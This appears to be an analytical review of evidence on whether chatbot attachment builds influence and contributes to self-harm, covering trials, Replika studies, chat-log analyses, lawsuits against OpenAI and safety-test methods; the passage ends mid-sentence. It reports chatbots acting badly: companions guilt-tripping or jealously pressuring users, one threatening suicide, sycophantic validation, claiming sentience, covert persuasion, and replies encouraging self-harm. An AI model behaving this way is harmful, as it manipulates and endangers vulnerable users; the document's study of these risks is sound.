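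One belief did change. After a month, people with a warm chatbot were 4.93 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious than people with a cold one. In the single-session trial, the difference was 0.88 points and indistinguishable from zero. Apparently nobody had to argue for the belief, although a chatbot that talks about its feelings is hardly neutral on the subject. The influence seems to have built up over the month, but a single session may have shifted the belief just as much, with the shift fading before anyone measured it. People in the single-session trial answered the question a month after their only conversation, whereas the others answered on their last day.

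### The persuasion results still to come

Half of the participants discussed UK policy with a chatbot that always argued in favour of a proposal. They rated their support for it from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, so the trial recorded opinion shifts every weekday for four weeks, with both warm and cold chatbots.

Kirk and colleagues do not report those shifts in their paper, which covers preferences, attachment and wellbeing. They are leaving the results on influence for a separate paper. Those results will include three weekly tasks in which participants discussed a moral dilemma, donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to stay in the study. If warm chatbots are more persuasive than cold ones, and the gap grows each week, that would be the first good experimental support for the claim that attachment increases influence. If the gap is absent or shrinks, as it did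 for engagement, premise 3 will look considerably weaker. Either way, the results would be about persuasion on policies and donations, not on how people see their own lives.

### Other trials of repeated use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

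The assigned conditions made little difference. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, personal conversation increased reliance compared with conversation about policy, so the two trials' results differ on whether personal topics create dependence.

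The adjustment for time makes even these small differences hard to interpret. People assigned to the expressive voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day on average, while those assigned to type spent 4.35. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the typing group. Comparing people who spent equal time means comparing different sorts of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

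In every condition, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. Daily use averaged 5.32 minutes, and individual averages ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. Suppose a participant's closest friend moves abroad in the second week, and he talks to the chatbot more because he is lonelier. He would appear in the data as a heavy user with a bad outcome, even if the chatbot had no effect on him or helped a little.

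Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which accounts for differences that already existed but not for events during the month. They first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so some people who quickly came to depend on the chatbot would already have had high scores. The correlation is still a good reason to investigate heavy users, since harm and distress would both be concentrated among them, but an evaluator can't tell from it which came first.

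The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused any of the changes over the month. Guingrich and Graziano included a comparison group without a chatbot in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant difference in social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only fairly large effects, around 0.4 SD or more without further adjustments. The result makes it unlikely that three weeks with a companion app greatly changes most people's social lives, but it does not rule out smaller effects.

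*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's memory strengthens attachment. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had either summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile from a long questionnaire, or no information about them. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, equally so in all three groups. Memory also made little difference to liking or health in the four-week trial. In that trial, warm chatbots without a memory still seemed more personalised to people than cold ones did, so warmth may create the impression of being known.

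In the DeepMind trial, people's willingness to take the chatbot's advice also rose over the five days. This is the nearest these trials come to showing influence growing alongside closeness, but it is weak evidence that closeness caused the growth. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, which could explain why they were more willing to take its advice. Everyone talked to some chatbot, so part of the rise may come from getting used to the study. The analysis also left out the roughly one in ten people who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot least.

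Closeness rose over five days in this trial, whereas feeling understood declined over four weeks in the earlier one. These results may be consistent, because Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly measurement on a Friday, after several conversations, when participants' sense of being understood may already have peaked. If so, a bond with a chatbot forms within days and then partly fades, at least among people paid to return.

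Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues also changed the chatbot before the main trial, because in a pilot it had sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense. Any careful research team would do the same, so before the measurements begin, trials like these tend to remove the behaviour most likely to hurt someone like Owen.

### Following a chatbot's advice

For self-harm, what people do matters more than their opinions or feelings of closeness. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Each person had only one conversation, but the researchers followed up two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

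In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. That chatbot had no instruction to give advice, though it may well have made suggestions, such as a hiking route. Since so many people reported following advice from a chat about their hobbies, the 75.6% can't be taken as a measure of how much the chatbot influenced people's lives. Some people may have remembered only the suggestions they liked, and some may have counted things they were going to do anyway, such as going to bed earlier. Others may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

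The difference of 16 percentage points is more informative, because those habits of memory and politeness should affect both groups. But it is still an imperfect estimate of the chatbot's influence. The control group received some real advice, which would make the difference too small. Advice about hobbies is also easier to follow than advice about a marriage, and the people discussing problems had more reason to act.

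Of the people with the most severe problems, who had the most to lose from bad advice, 62% said they had followed the advice. This was the lowest rate of any severity level, and it was close to the 59.5% among people who had talked about hobbies. The researchers did not ask the control group how serious their problems were, so there is no figure for people with equally severe problems who got no advice.

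The advice was mostly sensible. An automatic filter checked every message and replaced the 0.09% that were harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful message. The trial therefore shows that many people say they act on reasonable suggestions from a chatbot they have just met. This weakens the case that attachment is necessary for influence, but it leaves open whether people would follow harmful advice as readily. The researchers detected no lasting benefit from following the good advice, compared with talking about hobbies.

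### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of whether persuasion accumulates. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

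Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users sit through an open attempt to persuade them.

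How much this says about repetition depends on how often the policy came up. People who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go two months without mentioning economic policy. Suppose that a covert conversation were exactly as powerful as an open one, but that only some people ever had one. If 9.4% of them did, the average effect would be

0.094 × 0.36 ≈ 0.034 SD,

which is the result the trial found. At the other extreme, if everyone discussed the policy every week, the same result would mean that covert arguments do almost nothing.

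Fading also limits how far repeated influence can build up. In the levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of one conversation remained after a month. As a rough model, suppose that each exposure adds a shift s and that a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next exposure. After many exposures the total levels off at

s ÷ (1 − r).

If 40% of an effect remains after four weeks, about 80% remains after one week, and the total effect of weekly exposures levels off at roughly five times that of a single exposure. With nightly exposures, about 97% remains the next night, and the total levels off at roughly 30 times that of a single exposure. Real fading is unlikely to be this regular, and the tenth repetition of a point may add less than the first. But under this model, a subject that comes up every night can have a much larger effect than one that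 comes up occasionally. Owen talks about being a burden most nights, and few people talk about economic policy that often.

### Weak repetition or missing attachment

The eight-week result can be read in two ways. Repetition may add little to persuasion, in which case months of conversation with a chatbot would be much less dangerous than they sound. Or repetition may add little only when there is no attachment, in which case the result does not bear on Owen's case.

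The table compares the trials on the two things a researcher would need to vary or measure together to decide between these readings.

| Trial | Exposure | Attachment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | Varied at random through warmth, and measured | Recorded, but not yet reported |
| Fang and colleagues | Daily for four weeks | Measured as emotional dependence | Not a main outcome |
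| Guingrich and Graziano | Daily for three weeks | Companion chatbot against word games | Self-reported effects on social life |
| Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues | Daily for five days | Measured as closeness | Willingness to take advice |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation | Not varied | Self-reported advice-following |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of ordinary use | Not varied | Attitude to an economic policy |

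The evidence that repetition has a weak effect is partly indirect. Warm chatbots became less engaging with use, so their arguments probably didn't become steadily more compelling. The eight-week trial also fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't supply many of them, and repeating facts the user has already heard should add little.

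The main reason to think trials have missed an effect of attachment is that nobody has tested for one. The eight-week trial did nothing to encourage attachment, so it could not have found an effect that depends on it. The rise in willingness to take advice over five days and the change in beliefs about AI consciousness are both consistent with such an effect, but both have other explanations.

Whether a chatbot challenges or confirms a belief may matter as much as attachment. The covert chatbot argued against what people already thought, so it had to overcome their reasons. Owen's chatbot agrees with him, so he has no reason to argue back. He may repeat the thought more firmly the next night, and the chatbot would then agree with the firmer version. None of these trials measured what happens to a belief when a chatbot confirms it for weeks.

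The eight-week result should still lower confidence that influence accumulates. For covert arguments about politics, it now looks wrong to assume that two months of conversation must move opinions much further because ten minutes moves them by ten points, though that was a reasonable assumption before the result. A defender of the argument has to say what Owen's case adds (the bond, the agreement or the nightly return to the same subject), and no trial has shown that any of these makes influence build up.

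### Whether people pay attention

Some writers attribute the gap between laboratory results and the outside world to attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that people in an experiment, unlike voters, have agreed to read long, dense messages. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters during the 2026 US midterm elections reported that 1.7% replied. If its chatbot was as persuasive as the open conversation in the eight-week trial, 10,000 texts would produce 170 replies and about 36 changed minds.

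*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory experiments measure acceptance among people who are certain to receive the message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers getting attention the harder part, and David Rand, who co-wrote *Just the Facts*, makes a similar point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves open whether people would choose to have conversations as long as those in experiments.

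Tadepalli's evidence from the midterms is weaker than the reply rate. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted, but election results have many causes, and seeing an advertisement is different from talking with a chatbot. Simon also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Scarce attention makes AI persuasion less powerful than the laboratory results suggest, but it may still be at least as powerful as the methods campaigns already use.

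Companion users seem to be a clear exception because they already give the chatbot their attention. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Owen opens the app without prompting, writes long messages, reads the replies closely and raises the subject himself. He completes the first of the two steps every night, so a chatbot's influence depends only on whether he accepts what it tells him.

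The exception may be narrower than it looks, because Owen can withdraw his attention at any time. If the chatbot started arguing for a tax, he would probably get bored and change the subject or close the app. A chatbot that keeps users by pleasing them can't easily push them where they don't want to go. It can agree with them much more easily, and for Owen that is the greater danger.

The trials provide little evidence about people who keep coming back for reasons of their own. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, and Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues paid $20. Payment keeps people in a study after they lose interest, which probably lowers the average attachment. It also means that few participants joined because they had nobody else to talk to. Surveys that follow ordinary users for up to a year include more such people, but they don't randomly assign who gets a chatbot.

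## What companion app users, chat logs and lawsuits show

Premise 5 is that chatbots have influenced some users toward self-harm. Evidence on this has to come from ordinary use, because the trials included few people in crisis and tended to remove harmful replies. The evidence closest to self-harm is the weakest on cause and effect. Lawsuits concern actual deaths, but each presents one side's account of one person. Large surveys that follow people over time are better at separating causes from coincidences, but they measure loneliness. Interviews and chat logs are between lawsuits and surveys, both in how closely they relate to self-harm and in how well they show cause and effect.

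### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months to find out whether lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonely, or both. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each time, people reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, which could mean companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

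A single survey can show that chatbot users are lonelier than other people, but not why. Repeated surveys can do better because a cause has to come before its effect. The usual analysis of such data predicts each person's answer from their answers in the previous survey:

isolation now = a × isolation before + b × chatbot use before + other factors

If b is above zero, heavier users ended up more isolated than lighter users who started out equally isolated. Swapping isolation and chatbot use in the equation tests whether isolation leads to more use.

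Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months. On this measure, isolation and chatbot use seemed to influence each other. Four months later, people who had felt more isolated used chatbots more, and people who had used chatbots more felt more isolated. The second was a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

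In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to how stable social connection and feelings of isolation are. Social connection is close to a person's settled view of themselves, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change, while feelings of isolation come and go. Someone could feel isolated all winter and still think of themselves as having good friends.

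The difference might also be due to chance. One question is a noisier measure than a full questionnaire, and testing two measures in two directions means running four tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. A longer study could help decide between these explanations. If Dunn is right, several years of heavy use should reduce people's sense of connection too.

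Even a solid result could be due to a hidden cause, as in the four-week ChatGPT study. If Owen were slowly becoming depressed, he might start using a chatbot before he stopped seeing friends, even if the chatbot didn't cause him to withdraw. The researchers asked about events such as breakups and house moves, which accounts for some hidden causes, but people wouldn't report a slow decline as an event.

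Isolation matters here because both theories of suicide described earlier treat a lack of belonging or connection as part of what leads to suicidal desire. The survey is therefore evidence about one step toward self-harm, though most people in its sample did not use chatbots socially. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

Surveys that question people only once give less consistent results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that how much people used them did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were among the factors that mattered. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes research that linked confiding in a chatbot to worse wellbeing, whereas confiding in people is usually linked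 to better wellbeing. But people may confide more in chatbots because they already feel worse.

### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts. The researchers identified users by searching for phrases like "my Replika", then collected everything those users had posted on the site in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Software flagged posts whose wording resembled that of forums for people who were lonely, depressed or suicidal.

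The researchers compared 1,984 of these users with three other groups, matched on how active they had been, the words they used and how often they had already expressed distress. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If the flagged share of posts rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. This cancels out any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affected both equally.

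| Comparison group | People in the group | Extra rise in suicidal language among Replika users (points) | Extra rise in lonely language (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | 5,849 | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| Posted in forums about voice assistants | 5,657 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Did not post about AI assistants | 6,770 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

All six differences are statistically significant. Language associated with depression and stress also rose more among Replika users than in any comparison group.

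The software was right about 90% of the time on test posts, but when posts expressing suicidal thoughts are rare, most of the posts it flags can be false alarms. If one post in a hundred expresses suicidal thoughts, and the software is wrong about 10% of those posts and 10% of the rest, it would correctly flag 9 posts out of 1,000 and wrongly flag 99. Some of the rise may therefore come from writing that was merely sad or intimate, which is common in forums where people discuss their relationship with a companion.

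The timing is also a problem, because the "after" period starts with a person's first post in a Replika forum, and some people had probably used the app for months by then. They may have gone to the forum because something had gone wrong. Many users were upset, for example, when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. Others may have started using Replika during a bad period. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that interviewed users often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. Any of these could produce a rise in suicidal language even if Replika had no effect or helped a little. Difference-in-differences can't remove them, because they change over time and affect one group more than the other.

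Yuan and colleagues present their results as estimates of a causal effect, but warn against concluding that companions are good or bad for any particular person. Their evidence that people who join Replika forums are getting worse, on average, is stronger than their evidence that Replika is the reason. The first finding is still useful to a developer, because it means a companion app is likely to be talking to people while their risk is rising.

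### Companions that ask to be looked after

Interviews can't measure an effect either, but they can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to ask about in a survey. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. The relationships had lasted from a few months to two years. Six participants were involved with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

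Many of the companions expressed needs of their own. One man told his companion he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it, and she kept reassuring it without success. A third sent a woman notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with him instead.

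In the farewell experiments, people received such appeals from a companion they had known for 15 minutes, and many found the neediness annoying. People in long relationships seem to have taken neediness more seriously. Several told Chen and Hiniker that they felt responsible for the companion's feelings, which somewhat supports the idea that an appeal like "I need you" works better on attached users. But people put off by neediness would have been less likely to stay for months and then volunteer for the study.

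One AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end their relationship. The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created the companion and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the case is stronger evidence of the app's lack of safeguards than of the company's intentions.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. The companies do have a financial motive. One woman found that arguments with her companion used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to make up with it. But chat excerpts can't establish what a designer intended. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might play a jealous lover without anyone having planned it.

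In the interview most relevant to premise 3, a woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She said she trusted it more after that and asked for its judgement more often. This is one person's account of her own mind, but researchers could test whether agreement leads to trust and then to a greater willingness to be guided.

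Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 companion users, some of whom described withdrawing from other people. One said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. She had tried to put people first but kept ending up in bed alone, talking to the app. A man's chatbot advised him to reach out to more people, but he had nobody to reach out to. Others said their companions helped them relate to people. One man who ran out of things to say to a friend practised on a character who resembled her, and this helped him organise his thoughts.

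These accounts make it plausible that a companion can replace friends, one of the five ways a chatbot could contribute to self-harm. They also show that a companion can help people keep friends. We can't tell from sixteen or eighteen volunteers which is more common.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied are more complete, and some of the people who wrote them were suicidal. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers advertised a survey that asked people to upload their conversations. They received other logs through the Human Line Project, a community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some of the participants. After the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusional thinking, 19 people remained.

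Those people had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations, about four fifths of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers drew up 28 labels covering both what users wrote, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or isolation, and how chatbots replied, such as claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. They used a Gemini model to score how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

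The Gemini model flagged 81 user messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Two researchers read all of them and confirmed 69. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged self-harm or gave practical help with it in 9.9%, or about seven cases.

Seven is a small number to rely on, especially since the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to label the replies. A few of the seven could be mistakes, and a few other cases could have been missed. Chatbots failed to discourage self-harm much more often, in more than two cases in five. That isn't always a bad reply, since a chatbot might reasonably ask a question first, but it falls far short of the consistent response that developers say they aim for.

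One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The log shows that this person loved the chatbot, believed it was sentient and thought its developer was committing genocide. The log is a direct record of what the user and the chatbot wrote, so readers don't have to rely on a lawyer's account. But it can't show whether the delusions would have developed without the chatbot, or whether the person would have died without the delusions.

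Moore and colleagues also compared each message's labels with how many more messages followed in the same conversation, allowing for how far along the conversation already was. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was on average more than 50% longer. The two sides also seemed to encourage each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

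These are correlations, so romance may keep people talking, or people who intend to talk for a long time may be more inclined to become romantic. They also concern how long a conversation lasts rather than how dangerous it is. Evaluators would most like to know whether chatbots handled suicidal messages worse as conversations went on, but there were too few of these messages to tell.

The method is also limited because each label is based on only four messages. That is enough to identify a reply that encourages self-harm, but not the combined effect of months of mild agreement, so the 9.9% figure covers only the obvious failures.

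The 19 participants volunteered for a study of chatbot harm, so they are a highly selected group, more so than most. Medical records depend less on who volunteers. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. But these notes depend on the patient mentioning the chatbot and the psychiatrist suspecting it, so they may miss cases or include false ones.

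### Three lawsuits

The lawsuits describe the outcome that premise 5 is about. Three of the cases against OpenAI allege quite different things.

Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), Carrier alleges that Alice started using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computer problems and told it about her suicidal thoughts the following year. At first it told her to contact a crisis line or emergency services. Carrier alleges that Alice confided in ChatGPT more after OpenAI made its replies sound more human, and that it criticised her partner, validated her suicidal thoughts and urged her to keep talking to it. It also allegedly agreed when Alice said that crisis lines didn't help. Carrier alleges that Alice mentioned suicidal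 thoughts more than a dozen times, but OpenAI's safety systems never flagged the conversations for human review.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. It said the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available, and that it has continued to improve how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations with advice from mental health experts. Carrier is seeking damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to automatically end conversations about self-harm. Ending a conversation this way could be harmful if it left a person in crisis feeling abandoned.

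The strongest claims about attachment concern Austin Gordon, who died in October 2025, aged 40. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) draws on the complaint that Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, filed in January 2026. Gordon started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly to write silly stories. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, to see what it would say, and it answered that it appreciated him too. By 2025 it was answering that it loved him too. They had nicknames for each other, and after a breakup it promised that he could keep talking to it whatever he did. Gray alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT human-like and excessively sycophantic, with a memory that deepened the intimacy, and that her son became emotionally reliant on it. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o, which it released while Gordon was using ChatGPT, was too sycophantic.

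Tech Justice Law (2026), which is bringing the case with another firm, alleges that over three months ChatGPT led 15-year-old Mathias Habib, without being asked, into philosophical conversations that convinced him a good life was impossible. It says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This account comes only from the lawyers. OpenAI's general position is that it trains its models to direct people who express an intent to harm themselves toward help.

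If the allegations are true, the cases show different things. Habib's would be ordinary persuasion, in which a chatbot raised an idea and argued for it. This would have required little attachment to the chatbot, since his father describes only "a few conversations" over the three months. In Carrier's case, the chatbot allegedly agreed with thoughts Alice already had and turned her against her partner and crisis lines. Gordon's case is mainly about dependence.

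In both Gordon's and Carrier's cases, the relationship became closer over a year or more, which seems to support premise 4. But the product also changed during that time. If a chatbot says "I appreciate you" one year and "I love you" the next, the cause may be a new model rather than the user's continued use. We can't tell from the complaints how much each contributed, and Carrier herself blames the updates.

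Courts are still dealing with these cases. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of them are claims over the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By June, Carrier's lawyers counted 18 similar suits by families of people who had died by suicide or attempted it. In October, Habib's lawyers expected his case to join the others. Eight US states filed their own suits against OpenAI that month, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

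### What would have happened without the chatbot

To know whether a chatbot contributed to a death, we would have to know what the person would have done without it. We can't learn that from a legal complaint, even if every quotation in it is accurate.

Chat logs and lawsuits are hard to interpret partly because chatbots have so many users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and no effect on suicide. If 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, that is 10,000 deaths a year. If one in ten of those users had talked to the chatbot about their despair, 1,000 families could find the conversations, and many would reasonably suspect the chatbot. Some of the conversations would contain bad replies, since chatbots sometimes give them, and lawyers would take on the cases with the worst ones.

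Lawyers also choose which messages to quote. From the logs Moore and colleagues studied, someone arguing that chatbots are dangerous could quote the seven or so replies that encouraged or assisted self-harm, while the developer's lawyers could quote 39 that discouraged it or pointed to help.

Who first raised the subject of suicide is one clue to whether the chatbot mattered. Alice Carrier brought suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, so she was already at risk. Habib's lawyers say he was not at risk, so his case may be more informative. But families don't always know about suicidal thoughts, and some people attempt suicide without having had any before, so an unexpected death can happen with no chatbot involved.

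It also matters whether the chatbot turned the user away from a particular source of help. If the complete record showed that Alice was about to call a crisis line and changed her mind after ChatGPT agreed that calling was useless, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence, though it wouldn't prove that the call would have saved her. A trial could reveal complete logs and the company's internal records, which would be far better evidence than selected quotations. Even then, a verdict would concern one death and wouldn't show how many other users faced the same risk.

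### People who say a chatbot helped

By contrast, some student users of the companion app Replika credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts, according to *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024).

Like the plaintiffs in the lawsuits, the students can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicidal crises often pass quickly, and someone who was talking to Replika when one ended might credit the app. People whose suicidal thoughts got worse may have left the app, and those who died could not answer a survey. The technology has also changed. The students used an app built on GPT-3, which is several generations old, and many of the lawsuits concern a model that OpenAI says it has withdrawn.

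Experiments support a smaller benefit. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than activities such as watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In a week-long study, people consistently felt less lonely right after using the companion. Much of this research comes from the team that ran the farewell experiments, which found manipulation in these products.

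The 12-month survey and a randomised experiment together suggest that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a year. The Association for Psychological Science describes the experiment, from a study co-written by Folk and Dunn, which assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Dunn compares chatbots to crisps, which are fine for someone who is starving but a poor replacement for meals.

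Chatbots may also do more good when they have a specific purpose. In another experiment described in the same article, people facing a difficult conversation were more likely to have it if they practised with an AI first. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot, in which adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved more than people on a waiting list. Neither tool was a companion that people could talk to about anything all night, so neither result applies directly to Owen.

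None of the experiments on loneliness measured suicidal behaviour. A chatbot that relieves loneliness for an hour could help someone through the worst of a crisis, which might save their life, but it could also make it easier for them not to ring a friend. There is better evidence that companions comfort people than that they prevent self-harm. There is also better evidence that chatbots sometimes reply badly to suicidal users than that those replies cause deaths.

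Accounts of harm and accounts of help also come from people selected in different ways. Bereaved families file lawsuits, and people who feel damaged by chatbots upload their logs to a study of harm. Surveys of an app's current users reach people who liked it enough to keep using it. We therefore can't determine whether companions prevent more self-harm than they contribute to by comparing the number of lawsuits with the number of grateful students.

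Premise 5 requires only that chatbots have moved some users toward self-harm, so it doesn't depend on that balance. The logs are good evidence that chatbots have occasionally encouraged or assisted people who were already suicidal. So many people use chatbots, and small events can sometimes change the outcome of a crisis, so it would be surprising if no such reply had ever made a difference. The premise is probably true, although no single case proves it. By the same reasoning, at least some of the students who say Replika helped them are probably right.

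## What self-harm safety tests measure

Premise 6 is that existing self-harm safety tests don't measure influence that builds up through attachment. These tests include a user in distress, which persuasion tests leave out. Some run for 20 messages or more, and some penalise replies that encourage attachment. But they score what the chatbot writes, usually in conversations with no real person it could harm or help.

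### The usual procedure

Researchers can't ethically give a suicidal person a chatbot that may reply badly, so they simulate the person. Most tests follow roughly these steps:

1. Researchers write profiles of people in difficulty, often with clinicians. A profile covers the person's age, circumstances and way of writing, and sometimes what they are holding back.
2. A simulated user sends messages to the chatbot. It may be a fixed script, which gives every chatbot the same messages, or a language model playing the profile, which can react to what the chatbot says.
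3. Researchers and clinicians agree on criteria for good and bad replies. A good reply might ask directly about suicide, and a bad one might agree that the situation is hopeless.
4. An LLM judge reads the conversation and decides which criteria the replies meet.
5. People with relevant expertise check the criteria, a sample of the judge's decisions, or both.

A simulated user might write that his friends would be better off without him. The chatbot passes if it asks whether he is thinking about suicide and suggests someone he could call, and fails if it agrees with him.

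The criteria depend on expert opinion, and experts sometimes disagree. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and had poor agreement in their ratings, because they gave different weight to safety, to keeping the person engaged and to cultural context.

### Companion apps and general assistants in the same crisis

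In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a method they call MIRROR-Eval to test companion apps and general-purpose chatbots under the same conditions. Most of the researchers work for a Singaporean government agency. They wrote six user profiles, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each with one version in which the user has thoughts of suicide and another in which the user has a plan. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, played the users in conversations of 20 messages and 20 replies. Each of the eight chatbots had ten conversations with each version of each profile, for a total of 960. The researchers tested the public versions of the products, so the results include the effects of any instructions and filters the companies had added.

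GPT-5.4 judged the conversations on three dimensions:

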